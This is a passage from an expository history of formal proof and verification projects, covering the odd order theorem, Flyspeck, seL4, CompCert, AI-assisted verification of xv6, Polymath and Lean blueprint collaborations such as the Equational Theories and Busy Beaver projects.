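Only about 40,000 of the 150,000 lines correspond to the two books, with four or five lines of formal proof for each line of text. Almost 80% of the development is more general mathematics that the books assume, such as linear algebra and Galois theory. The team built it in stages, from basic group theory upward. They stopped to consolidate after each burst of new material and enforced uniform names across several sites. Gonthier and colleagues say that they had to correct or rephrase a few arguments in the books, but that getting the libraries right took the most time.

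The order of work made sense because the proof was stable. Group theorists had spent thirty years simplifying it before Gonthier's team began, so the team could tell which background theories it would need. Hales could not have known this about his own proof in 2003, four years before Marchal's idea changed it.

### How a definition sets the later cost

In a textbook, a subgroup of G is itself a group, and its elements are elements of G. The obvious approach in Coq is to make every group a separate type (a kind of object, like "whole number" or "list"), but then an element of the subgroup is not an element of G. Somebody has to define a map from the subgroup to G and mention it in every argument that involves both, and the odd order proof moves between subgroups constantly.

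Gonthier's team avoided this by treating the groups in an argument as subsets of one large group with a single multiplication. This loses no generality, because two unrelated groups always fit inside a larger one, their direct product. The team created a new type only when the multiplication changed.

The team also had to decide how to handle operations that are not always defined. Two subgroups have a direct product inside the large group only if they commute and share nothing but the identity. The team let the product always exist, and made it the empty set when the subgroups share more than the identity, so that nobody had to prove these conditions every time they wrote a product. This made statements shorter, but some lemmas needed an extra condition. A reader who doesn't know the convention could misread such a statement, and perhaps for this reason the team also published a file that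 states the odd order theorem from scratch in bare Coq, without special notation.

Gonthier compares this kind of work to software engineering. The abstract for his talk *Proof Engineering, from the Four Colour to the Odd Order Theorem* describes replacing mathematicians' loose conventions with "rigorous interfaces". For example, when someone writes the intersection of two subgroups, Coq automatically infers that the result is also a group.

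A more recent project gives a rough idea of the savings. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a new formalization of the odd order theorem in Lean, based on the same two books. The part specific to the theorem takes 626,021 lines, compared with 40,549 in Coq. Line counts are a crude measure, and differences in language and style could explain some of this fifteenfold gap, but probably not all of it.

Flyspeck's definition of a planar graph, by contrast, came from a program that Hales had written around 1993 with no thought of verification. The program stored the same information about a graph in several places, so the formal proof needed a series of lemmas just to show that the copies agreed. Hales then had to verify code that others had translated from Java to ML, then to Isabelle, then to HOL Light. He describes this as very unpleasant and says that other algorithms would have worked.

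Most of Flyspeck's lemmas also state only what the proof of the Kepler conjecture needed, which was quicker but left less for others to use. Hales thinks the project would benefit from a reorganization like the one Gonthier's library had. The more reusable parts are Solovyev's tools for inequalities and linear programs, which work on their own, and Harrison's general libraries for HOL Light, which grew largely because Flyspeck needed them. Even these needed upkeep, and when Harrison later changed how his library handles limits, someone had to update Flyspeck's scripts.

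### The plan for one library of everything

Some researchers had wanted to start with the library, without a target theorem. *The QED Manifesto* (1994), an anonymous document, proposed a computer system that would represent "all important mathematical knowledge and techniques", with computer-checked proofs. In May 1994 Argonne National Laboratory hosted a workshop on the idea, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. Researchers came from about ten existing projects, including HOL and Coq. Argonne reported that the aim was to understand how such programs might be organized into one system, not to pick any of them. The plan called for cooperation among mathematicians, research agencies, universities and corporations. nLab's *The QED Project* dates the project's end to around 1996.

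Freek Wiedijk, who had advised Hales to use HOL Light, explained the failure in his 2007 paper *The QED manifesto revisited*. He thought the main reason was that very few people worked on formalization, because it had no killer application. Someone who formalized a theorem worked hard and ended up with a folder of files that had no immediate use, while the ordinary proof was already beautiful and easier to understand. The second reason was that formal proofs looked like source code, which most mathematicians do not enjoy reading.

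Wiedijk also thought that none of the proof assistants was good enough yet. In HOL Light, for example, it was awkward even to state that every field has an algebraic closure, because the system has no way to refer to all fields at once. He objected to Coq because its logic leaves out principles that most mathematicians use, such as proof by contradiction. Five years later Gonthier's team completed a formal proof of the odd order theorem in Coq without adding those principles, so their absence was a smaller obstacle than he supposed, at least for experts working on finite groups.

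His advice on organization has held up better. He advised that a project should start with a few people and a clear focus, and should not depend on hoping that others will do the work. Flyspeck and the odd order project each had a leader who personally did much of the work and a theorem whose proof would complete the project, while QED had neither. Wiedijk also expected one system to displace the others, and thought it was wasted effort to make them exchange results. Flyspeck's hand translation supports at least the narrower point that a single project should try hard to stay in one system.

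Wiedijk could not work out how to run a library that is open to many contributors and still well organized. He counted three existing libraries with many contributors but little order, and two orderly ones with few contributors. He estimated that formalizing undergraduate mathematics alone would take more than a hundred work-years, so a small group could not do it. Fifteen people working under strict discipline had made Gonthier's library coherent, but they were colleagues with a common leader. In 2020 Buzzard's *QED manifesto revisited* brought the problem to the Lean community's chat forum, where the volunteers behind Mathlib were already trying to solve it.

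## 2006 onward: proofs about working software

Wiedijk complained that formalizing a theorem produced only files of no immediate use. Proofs about software are an exception, because people run the programs the theorems describe. Two early cases are seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler. Both are well over a decade old, so we can compare what their developers proved with the faults found later.

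### Three descriptions of one kernel

The kernel of an operating system (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant) is the part with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. seL4 is a very small kernel. Its Australian developers moved device drivers into ordinary programs, which left 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, a readable form of the processor's instructions.

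Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the C code does only what a much simpler description allows. They used three descriptions of the kernel, which differ in how much they pin down. Take the scheduler, which decides which thread (roughly, which running program) gets the processor next:

1. In the abstract specification, the scheduler picks any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread. There is no rule for choosing.
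2. In the executable model, it searches one queue per priority level, from the highest down, and picks the first ready thread.
3. The C code does the same search with pointers and arrays, tuned for speed.

A refinement proof links each layer to the next. The team first defined when a state of the C program corresponds to a state of the model, such as when a chain of pointers in memory corresponds to a queue. They then proved that whenever the two are in corresponding states and the C code takes a step, the model can take a step that leaves them in corresponding states again. So the kernel never does anything the model doesn't allow, however long it runs.

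A second proof of the same kind shows that the model refines the abstract specification. The specification allows the scheduler to pick any ready thread, so the model's scheduler meets it by picking the first ready thread in the highest queue. The proof would fail if the scheduler sometimes picked a thread still waiting for a message. Together, the two proofs show that the C code refines the abstract specification.

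| Layer | Size | Proof linking it to the layer above |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | |
| Executable model | 13,000 lines of Isabelle, generated from 5,700 lines of Haskell | 110,000 lines, 8 person-years |
| C code | 8,700 lines | 55,000 lines, under 3 person-years |

Tools and general libraries took another 9 person-years, for a total of about 20. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take about 6 person-years with the same methods.

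Most of the work in the first proof went into invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every kernel operation. For example, the priority queues must agree with the separate record of which threads are ready. The team proved more than 150 invariants. Each took a lot of work because any part of the kernel might break it, so the team had to check it against every part.

The middle layer also let kernel developers and the verification team work together. The developers wrote it in Haskell, a programming language, and ran it on simulated hardware, while software translated it into Isabelle for the verification team. Cock, Klein and Sewell (2008) report that their method also let members of the verification team work largely independently of one another on a single proof of 100,000 lines.

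Student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the main work of verifying it began. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were simple slips, such as typos and misreadings of the model. One place in the code checked for zero to detect "no interrupt", but the interrupt controller used 0xFF. An earlier proof, linking the model to the abstract specification, had uncovered deeper errors. It led to about 300 changes in the specification and 200 in the model. About half of these changes fixed bugs in the algorithms or design.

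### What the proof assumes

Isabelle works from the kernel's actual source file. According to *Which code is verified?*, a forum answer from the project, every C function in that file either has a proof, is covered by an explicit assumption, or is never called by the kernel. The proof fails if anything is missing, so it is hard to leave a function out by accident.

The assumptions have changed since 2009. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives the current list, and these are the main entries:

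| Assumption | Current position |
|---|---|
| The compiler translates the C code correctly | No longer needed on some processor types |
| The assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on ARM processors) | Still assumed, after manual review |
| The boot code leaves the kernel in the right starting state (about 1,200 lines) | Still assumed, though the team verified the design of an earlier version |
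| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | Still assumed |
| No device overwrites the kernel's memory directly | Still assumed, so drivers for such devices need their own proofs |
| The hardware works as the formal model predicts | Still assumed |

In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013), the team removed the compiler assumption by checking the compiler's output for this one program, rather than verifying a compiler. An automatic tool proves that the machine code matches the C code, and it can repeat the check if someone recompiles the kernel.

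Virtual memory, the mechanism that keeps programs out of each other's data, is a partial exception to the list. The team proved conditions under which the kernel's own memory behaves normally, but Isabelle does not check that the set of conditions is complete. The developers say users have to trust them that it is.

According to the project's website, seL4 has had no functional-correctness defects in its verified code since 2009, in either testing or use. Over that time, people found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. This is the developers' own count, but it is still impressive because unverified configurations of the same kernel have had defects. The developers run hundreds of tests for every code change, including some on verified code to check whether the specification describes what people wanted.

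### What it costs to change verified code

Klein and colleagues changed the kernel several times while they were verifying it, and recorded what that did to the proof:

- Small local optimizations were cheap to re-verify, roughly in proportion to their size.
- A new system call that combined existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a person-week to prove.
- Interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several person-months to build and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.
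- "Reply capabilities", which are single-use permissions to answer a message, changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

The last change took a lot of work because the kernel had created and deleted permissions only under strict conditions, and now it had to do so on the fly. That broke existing invariants. Some of the conditions the new proofs needed turned out to be false, so the team had to find replacements and prove them for the whole kernel. The number of lines changed would have been a poor predictor of the work involved. This suggests finding out which results in a body of safety theory rely on a definition before agreeing to improve it.

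Keeping code and proof consistent also takes a routine. NICTA's *3 Years After L4 Verified* (2012) shows a loop in which the verification team reports bugs to the kernel team, and changes to the code lead to rework on the proofs. Ordinary tests can catch a bad change before anyone tries to verify it. Verified code also no longer needs fixes for implementation bugs, which offsets some of this work.

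### CompCert and six years of computer time

A compiler turns source code into instructions for a processor, and a faulty one can undo a proof about the source code. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, describes CompCert, a C compiler with a proof in Coq. Write Comp(S) = OK(C) if the compiler accepts source program S and produces code C, and S ⇓ B if running S gives behavior B, meaning its inputs and outputs and whether it stops. The theorem is that for every S, C and B,

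if Comp(S) = OK(C), S ⇓ B, and B is not "going wrong", then C ⇓ B.

"Going wrong" means doing something undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. The theorem does not cover programs that do this, or cases where the compiler reports an error. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so ordinary testing has to show that the real compiler is useful.

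CompCert compiles a program in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages. The whole chain preserves the program's behavior if each pass does, so Leroy could prove the passes correct one at a time. One hard step assigns the program's variables to the processor's few registers, where two variables in use at the same time must not share a register. Good assignments are hard to find but easy to check, so CompCert uses an unverified search followed by a small verified checker. Formal projects can use AI in the same way wherever an answer is easier to check than to find.

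The first version took 42,000 lines of Coq and about 3 person-years, and 76% of the lines were for the correctness proof. By 2018 it had grown to about 100,000 lines and 6 person-years, according to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*.

An outside group then tried hard to break it. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes the group's tool, Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have exactly one correct result. The group compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the majority's, that compiler probably had a bug. In three years the group reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

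CompCert had bugs too. One test function returned the result of `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the result should always be 1 (true), but the code CompCert generated returned 0. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which nobody had verified. Another problem was in the specification, where the formal description of the PowerPC processor left out the size limit on a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore generate an instruction with a number too big to fit. The assembler, a separate program that handles the compiler's output, rejected it.

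Leroy's team extended the proof to cover more of the front end, partly because of these reports. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of computer time testing CompCert and found no errors in its middle stages, though they found such errors in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which they could not find any wrong-code errors.

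This is good evidence that the proof covered the faults it was supposed to cover, but the test had gaps. Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic, strings, recursion or dynamic memory allocation. It would also miss a mistake that all the compilers shared, though the researchers never saw even two unrelated compilers make the same mistake. An unverified compiler can also pass such a test if it is well debugged. John Regehr, who helped write Csmith, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.1 and found no bugs, but he found none in GCC or Clang either. Compiler developers had already fixed most of the bugs found with Csmith, so there were probably no easy ones left for it to find.

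Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) later reviewed CompCert's remaining bugs in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* and found none in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, where unverified code expands and prints the assembly instructions. For example, it printed the arguments of a rarely used multiply-and-add instruction in the wrong order. Specialists had paid more attention to exotic risks, such as faults in the tool that turns Coq definitions into a running program, but the review found no bugs caused by that tool.

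### What a theorem does not settle

A proof can show that a kernel's C code refines its specification. To conclude that the kernel in a particular device will not crash, someone must also argue that the chip behaves like the model and that the boot code worked correctly. The evidence for that comes from tests, reviews and experience, and the conclusion is no more certain than the weakest part of that evidence.

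A correct proof can still miss a failure if the specification or hardware model it relies on is incomplete. seL4 has a theorem that secrets do not leak between isolated programs, but its hardware model leaves out timing. A program that infers a secret from how long an operation takes would not contradict the theorem. Monniaux and Boulmé describe a similar hidden error in CompCert, whose specification omitted the fact that certain operations on some processors overwrite the register holding a function's return address. This was harmless at the time because the compiler never kept anything important in that register. But a developer could have added a standard optimization that used it to hold a needed value, proved the optimization correct, and produced a compiler that generates broken code.

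Critics of verification therefore say that it only moves trust from the program to the specification. Klein and colleagues accept that their proof cannot show that the specification is what users want, but reply that there is much less to trust. Written in the same notation, the abstract specification is a third the size of the C code and uses simpler ideas. The executable model does not need to be trusted, because it is only a step in the proof. People can inspect, test and shorten the list of things that must still be trusted, as happened with the compiler.

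I think that reply works for a kernel. It depends on a specification much simpler than the system and a testable model of the system's surroundings. Engineers can model a chip from its manual. Proposals to prove guarantees about AI systems would need a comparable model of the people and institutions those systems affect.

### AI agents cut the cost

In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* showed two reasoning models failing on a lemma from seL4 because they misapplied one of its standard proof commands. By September, two MIT researchers, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, had used AI agents to verify a whole kernel (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). The kernel was xv6, a small Unix-style kernel that students extend in lab exercises and that was not designed with verification in mind.

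| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | About 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
| Effort | About 20 person-years | 102 days, two authors |
| Level of the proof | C source | Machine code |
| Processor cores | One | Eight |
| Proof that every kernel call finishes | Yes | No |

If the two authors did all the human work, it took less than seven person-months. The comparison is rough, because they could build on an existing framework for reasoning about concurrent programs and an official formal model of the RISC-V processor, and they proved less about whether the system keeps making progress. But their theorem also covers boot code, assembly code, caches and direct memory access by devices, and the seL4 proof still assumes that most of these behave correctly. The saving in human work is very large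 even after allowing for these differences.

The researchers laid out the overall plan and were heavily involved in designing the intermediate specifications. Their prompts were, in total, about three times as long as the paper.

A reader needs to trust the proof checker, the model of the machine and the final theorem, which concerns what appears on the console. For example, if the user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only "hello world" or one of a list of errors. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem, but running xv6 confirmed that it does respond. If the user overwrites the shell program, the theorem no longer restricts the output, but it still guarantees that the kernel stays intact.

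The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and corrected one of its own assumptions by finding a bug in the official RISC-V model. The researchers had also wrongly assumed that a processor core running a user's program is always awake, until the proof forced them to account for an instruction that lets the program put the core to sleep.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich have since moved the entire proof from Rocq to Lean, which suggests that large-scale rewriting is now practical too. Maintenance should therefore take less work, at least when the old invariants still hold and only their proofs need repair. A change like seL4's reply capabilities would still require a person or an agent to work out which new invariants are true.

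## 2009 to 2025: open collaborations and the blueprint

Wiedijk could not see how a library could be both open to many contributors and well organized. Proof projects face the same difficulty. From 2009, several let anyone with an internet connection join. Early projects took place in blog comments and relied on participants to check one another's work. In later ones, a proof assistant checked contributions, so organizers could accept proofs from strangers.

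### Proofs in a comment thread

In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist at Cambridge, asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a hard mathematical problem together in public. The first Polymath project began a few days later. Its goal was an elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a statement about a many-dimensional version of tic-tac-toe. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in 1991, but with advanced tools from another field. The project's rules discouraged people from working at length on their own without reporting back to the blog, according to *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012).

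Gowers announced a proof six weeks later. Turning it into a paper took about six months, partly because the argument was spread over hundreds of comments. Scientific American's *Project Polymath* found the project a bit disappointing in one way, since the core of this supposedly massive collaboration was just six people, all professional mathematicians.

Later studies found much the same pattern:

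- Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The polymath project*, mapped 1,228 comments from the first project. Gowers and Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, wrote the most, but some people who commented only a few times had a large effect on the final proof.
- Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues (2021), in *A collaborative path to scientific discovery*, studied five projects with between 57 and 199 contributors each. In four of them, the most active 10% of people wrote about 80% of the posts. Doubling the number of people active on a given day went with about 2.75 times as many posts, though a post is not the same as progress.
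- Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, in *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, compared Polymath with similar online sessions on Olympiad problems. Activity was more concentrated in a few people when the problem was real research.

Gargiulo and colleagues also tried to measure who brought in new ideas, by looking for posts whose mathematical vocabulary differed from that of earlier posts but resembled that of later ones. In three projects, the most active participants wrote a disproportionate share of these posts, but in one, the occasional contributors did. The measure is crude, but it suggests that openness helped mainly by letting in an occasional useful idea, while a handful of people did most of the work.

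### A production line for prime gaps

The busiest of the five projects began in 2013, after Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70 million apart. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014) collects the participants' accounts of how they lowered that number.

Zhang's bound comes from a list of k whole numbers that is "admissible", meaning that for every prime p, the list misses at least one of the possible remainders on division by p. For example, 0, 2, 6 is admissible, but 0, 2, 4 is not, because dividing by 3 gives all three remainders. Zhang used k = 3,500,000, and the bound on the gap is the width of an admissible list of that length. Mathematicians could therefore improve the bound by making the argument work for a smaller k or by finding a narrower list.

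The participants soon split into five groups, which Tao compared to a factory production line. Two groups improved estimates of how evenly the primes are spread, and a third combined them. A fourth converted the result into a smaller k, and a fifth looked for a narrow list of that length. Each group could use another's improvements without following the proofs. Within months, they reduced k to 632 and the bound to 4,680. Their paper had 163 pages, three times as many as Zhang's, and no participant had needed to understand all of it during the research.

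Then James Maynard, who had stayed away from the project to avoid competing with it, found a simpler method that gave a bound of 600. His method did not use the new estimates about primes, which had been the hardest part of the work. Tao had independently begun to reach similar conclusions. Maynard joined a second phase of the project, which lowered the bound to 246.

In *Strength in numbers* (2014), Tao says that crowdsourcing works better when a problem splits into independent parts within reach of known techniques, and that projects needing "a genuinely new idea" had not been very successful. Several Polymath projects stalled. Polymath4 set out to beat the fastest known deterministic method for finding large primes, but published only a modest partial result. Gargiulo and colleagues report that six of the fifteen projects after the first led to a peer-reviewed paper.

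Some participants also doubted whether anyone could vouch for the whole proof. Wouter Castryck, who worked on the lists, was uncomfortable being a coauthor of arguments he had not fully followed. Emmanuel Kowalski checked the paper line by line and found one minor mistake, and the referees then found a few more. Kowalski thought that a paper this long could contain serious errors if a loose group wrote it without a strong leader like Tao.

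Credit was another worry. Polymath papers appeared under a shared pseudonym, and Maynard and Pace Nielsen, who did not yet have permanent posts, knew that hiring or tenure committees might not count the work.

### How a blueprint works

A proof assistant can do the kind of checking Kowalski did by hand, but someone still has to divide the proof into pieces that strangers can work on. Lean users developed a way to do this in the Liquid Tensor Experiment.

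At the end of 2020 Peter Scholze, another Fields medalist, challenged users of proof assistants to verify a theorem he had recently proved with Dustin Clausen. Only the Lean community responded (Buzzard, 2021, *What is the point of Lean's mathematics library?*). The theorem followed from a technical lemma, which volunteers including Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz proved first, in about half a year. Scholze then announced that they had verified the whole part of the argument he had been unsure about. They still had to develop a lot of background algebra to get from the lemma to the theorem, and the whole project took about eighteen months, according to *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). By starting with the doubtful part, the team gave Scholze most of what he wanted in about a third of the time.

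The volunteers planned their work with a blueprint, which is a human-readable proof plan cut into small statements. Hales had written one for Flyspeck as a book. Massot and others built software that links such a document to the Lean code. Each entry has four parts:

- a definition or statement in ordinary mathematical language
- a short sketch of the proof, if there is something to prove
- a list of the other entries it relies on
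- the name of the matching item in Lean

The software uses these to draw a dependency graph. A node's outline shows the status of its statement, and its fill shows the status of its proof. Blue means the prerequisites are in place and someone can start, and green means the work is finished. So a newcomer can look for a blue node and ignore the rest of the proof.

The blueprint's text has to make sense to people who do not read Lean. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) has AI agents write the blueprint and instructs them to write statements that readers can understand without looking up references, keep proof sketches to a sentence or two, and leave out all traces of code.

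### Three weeks in 2023

The project that made blueprints widely known concerned the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. Imre Ruzsa published the conjecture in 1999 and credited it to Katalin Marton, as Quanta Magazine's *A Team of Math Proves a Critical Link Between Addition and Sets* (2023) explains. It concerns sets of equal-length strings of 0s and 1s, which are added position by position without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. For such a set A, A + A is the set of all sums of two members. A + A is typically much larger than A, but if A is a subgroup, the sum of two members is always another member, so A + A is no larger than A.

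The conjecture is about the sets in between. If A + A is at most K times as large as A, then shifted copies of some subgroup no larger than A should cover A, and the number of copies needed should be at most a constant times a fixed power of K. Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Tao proved this in November 2023, with a limit of 2K¹² copies.

Tao decided to formalize the proof at once. On November 13, Commelin, Tao and Birkbeck (2023) were discussing a chat channel for the project. On December 5, Tao (2023) announced in *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?* that Lean had accepted the theorem with no `sorry` left. He thanked about twenty people by name, including Yaël Dillies, who had got the project running in 48 hours.

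Tao adapted much of the blueprint from the paper and wrote it before most of the Lean code existed. Most of the argument used a quantity called the Ruzsa distance, which nobody had yet defined in Lean. Tao suggested that people could start anyway by writing placeholder lemmas about the distance and building on those.

### One lemma from plan to finished

The group later went on to a more general version of the theorem. It uses the "multidistance" of several random variables, which is defined through entropy. The entropy H(X) measures how uncertain the value of X is. For independent variables X₁, …, Xₘ, the multidistance is

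D = H(X₁ + … + Xₘ) − (H(X₁) + … + H(Xₘ))/m,

or the entropy of the sum minus the average entropy. One small lemma says that D is never negative. Such a lemma goes through these steps:

1. An organizer adds the definition of D and the lemma to the blueprint. The entry for the lemma points to the definition and to an earlier result, which says that adding two independent variables gives a sum with at least as much entropy as either of them.
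2. Someone writes the definition and the statement in Lean, with a `sorry` for the proof. Since the earlier result already has a proof, the node turns blue.
3. Tao posts a list of open tasks with a guess at the difficulty of each. The list described this lemma as one that should follow quickly from the earlier result. Volunteers claim tasks in the chat, first come, first served, and Tao writes their names on the list.
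4. A volunteer, in this case Arend Mellendijk, supplies the proof. Using the earlier result repeatedly shows that the sum has at least as much entropy as each Xᵢ on its own, so it has at least as much as their average.
5. Lean compiles the project with the new proof in place. The node turns green, and lemmas that were waiting for it may turn blue.

When Tao posted that list, the graph had about 46 blue nodes. People could accept the proof without knowing Mellendijk or trusting the algebra, but they still had to read the statement it proved.

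Tao was struck by how well Lean and the blueprint separated different kinds of work. People could prove a lemma without understanding the whole proof. Mathematicians who understood the whole proof could edit the blueprint without knowing Lean, and Lean experts could improve the definitions without knowing the field. But he also concluded that writing and maintaining the blueprint was as important as formalizing it. This project was short enough for one person to write the blueprint in advance. A larger one would need a sizable group to develop it during the formalization.

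### Twenty-two million small questions

In September 2024 Tao launched a project with no existing proof to follow. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than fifty people finished it in seven months.

The project concerns an operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements of a set into a third. A law is an equation that must hold for all elements, such as the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x. There are 4,694 different laws that use ◇ at most four times. The goal was to determine, for every ordered pair of different laws, whether the first implies the second, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

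The associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z, does not imply the commutative law. A counterexample is the set {0, 1} with x ◇ y always equal to x. Both sides of the associative law then equal x, but the commutative law fails because 0 ◇ 1 is 0 and 1 ◇ 0 is 1. The same example refutes every implication from a law it satisfies to a law it breaks. An example that satisfied exactly half of the laws would refute about 5.5 million implications.

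| Answer | How many | What settled them |
|---|---|---|
| True | About 8.2 million | Mostly automated theorem provers, which search for proofs without human guidance. Only 10,657 implications needed a direct proof, and the others follow from those |
| False, with a tiny counterexample | More than 96% of the 13.9 million false ones | A search of every operation on up to four elements, which took 165 processor-hours and produced 524 examples |
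| False, but harder | Most of the rest | Families of larger or infinite examples that people devised, often with software searching within a family |
| False, and hardest | About two dozen | Delicate constructions that people made for the individual case |

The hardest implication took several months to refute, and several contributors wrote the formal proof, which ran to just over 4,000 lines. Participants used language models mainly to write code for displaying the results, although people had hoped early on that the models would write many of the proofs. The publicly available models of the time were much less effective than the older automated provers.

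The organizers automated much of what Tao had done by hand a year earlier. Contributors claimed tasks by commenting on GitHub, a website for shared code, and a script made sure only one person held each task at a time. Finished work then went through Lean, two other checking tools and a human reviewer.

The blueprint had a different role here because nobody could plan proofs that did not exist yet. People found work by looking at displays of the implications still open, and they used the blueprint to record the techniques they had used.

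Lean checked only about 600,000 of the implications. Programs outside Lean derived the remaining millions from them, so no single formal theorem states the whole result. The contributors also tried to settle the same questions for finite sets, where one question and its mirror image are still open. They obtained several false proofs for that question because of how Prover9, an automated prover, handles a missing "for all". It applies the "for all" to the whole formula instead of the part the user intended, and then correctly proves the wrong statement.

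Bolan and colleagues also suspect that they brought in automated provers too early and so missed some proofs that people would have found more interesting. For one law, however, they developed a sophisticated theory that they would not have developed if someone had first found the finite counterexamples that later made it unnecessary.

### The fifth Busy Beaver value

Another open group had settled an even larger collection of cases a few months before that project began, with much less central planning. It studied Turing machines, minimal computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape, and considered only those with five internal states and the symbols 0 and 1. For each combination of state and symbol, a rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Some of these machines halt when started on a tape of zeros, and others run forever. The Busy Beaver value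 S(5), also written BB(5), is the largest number of steps that any of these machines takes before halting.

In 1989 two researchers found a five-state Turing machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. To show that this is the record, someone had to prove that no five-state machine that runs longer ever halts. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) explain how they proved this.

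There are about 16.7 trillion possible sets of rules, but most of them need no separate study. If the first rule a machine uses is to leave the 0 alone, move right and stay in the same state, the machine will move right forever, whatever its nine other rules are. This one case covers about 794 billion sets of rules. The group filled in each rule only when a machine first needed it, which left 181,385,789 machines. Contributors wrote "deciders", programs that recognize particular kinds of endless behavior. No decider worked on the last thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps.

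Tristan Stérin started the collaboration in 2022 with a website, a chat server and a wiki. Most contributors had no academic affiliation, most had never met, and some were anonymous. At first they accepted a decider only if someone else had independently reproduced its results and a written proof showed it was correct. This standard was already stricter than that of the 1983 proof of S(4), whose author examined printouts of the last few machines and was satisfied that they would never stop.

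In the spring of 2024 a contributor known as mxdys released a Coq proof that covered everything, including the list of machines. It built on two years of the group's work and added many new ideas. The group had generally believed that producing the list inside a proof assistant would take too much computing. The proof first took about 13 hours to run on an ordinary laptop, and later 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq needs to check only one 121-line file, which contains the theorem and its definitions. Coq experts then joined the group to review the proof and make sure it didn't exploit a bug.

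The group accepted contributions in any programming language, which helped because nobody needed permission to try Coq. But this openness also had drawbacks. About 400 people wrote 135,000 chat messages, many newcomers said they felt overwhelmed, and the group needed dedicated "research maintainers" to keep track of what it knew.

### Buzzard's five-year project

Since 2024 Buzzard has led a project at Imperial College London to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, with a five-year, £1 million grant from EPSRC, a British research council. *Formalizations in LEAN* reports that his goal under the grant is to reduce the theorem to major results from the 1980s, without proving those results. Buzzard has said he "cannot formalize it alone", and the project uses a public blueprint and the Equational Theories Project's system for claiming tasks.

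The subject makes this a harder test of the model. While Tao's 2023 project was under way, Buzzard, posting as xenaproject (2023), cautioned that such speed was so far possible only in combinatorics. He said that in number theory, even stating the main theorems of recent papers by two of his colleagues would be an extremely long project.

Claude agents completed a formal proof of the theorem first, in 2026, but The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* points out that Buzzard still has work to do. His grant also commits him to adding foundational number theory to Mathlib and producing a document in which people can explore the modern proof.

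### Stable definitions and a few coordinators

The open projects moved fastest when the definitions were easy. The Equational Theories Project could start with little more than the definition of an operation on a set, so people without graduate training could contribute. Tao's 2023 project spent significant effort in its first few days deciding how to represent entropy in Lean. That work stayed in the project's own files, and its page, *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture*, notes that Mathlib has no Shannon entropy.

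People can sometimes work around a missing definition, as they did with the Ruzsa distance, but only if they already agree on the properties the defined object should have. This approach would have worked poorly for the debate theorem while the meaning of "stable" was still changing, because each change could have invalidated lemmas that volunteers had already proved.

Having parts that were useful on their own also helped. In the Equational Theories Project, a technique that failed on the hardest implications might still settle thousands of easier ones, and everyone could see the number of open questions fall. Volunteers can't make comparable partial progress on a proof that depends on one missing idea. Polymath's stalled projects often depended on such an idea, which a proof assistant would not have supplied.

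All of these projects needed coordinators. Bolan and colleagues compare their maintainers to the lead scientist and senior postdocs of a large experiment. Maintainers create tasks, review definitions, repair scripts and help people who are stuck. Lean could not do these jobs. For example, a simple indexing error in a script could have led contributors to work on many spurious conjectures without Lean reporting anything wrong.

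The project began with too few maintainers, and some early decisions became hard to undo. Contributors built a theory of "free magmas" before anyone realized that Mathlib already had one, and by then switching to Mathlib's version did not seem worth the effort. Bolan and colleagues advise other projects to assemble a team of maintainers before inviting contributors.

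## 2017 to 2025: keeping a shared formal library alive

The Equational Theories Project built its own theory of free magmas, which did little harm because the project's files only had to serve one goal. In a shared library, the same duplicate would cause trouble for years. Some later lemmas would use one version and some the other, and eventually somebody would have to prove that the two agree, as Flyspeck's team did for its two notions of a planar graph.

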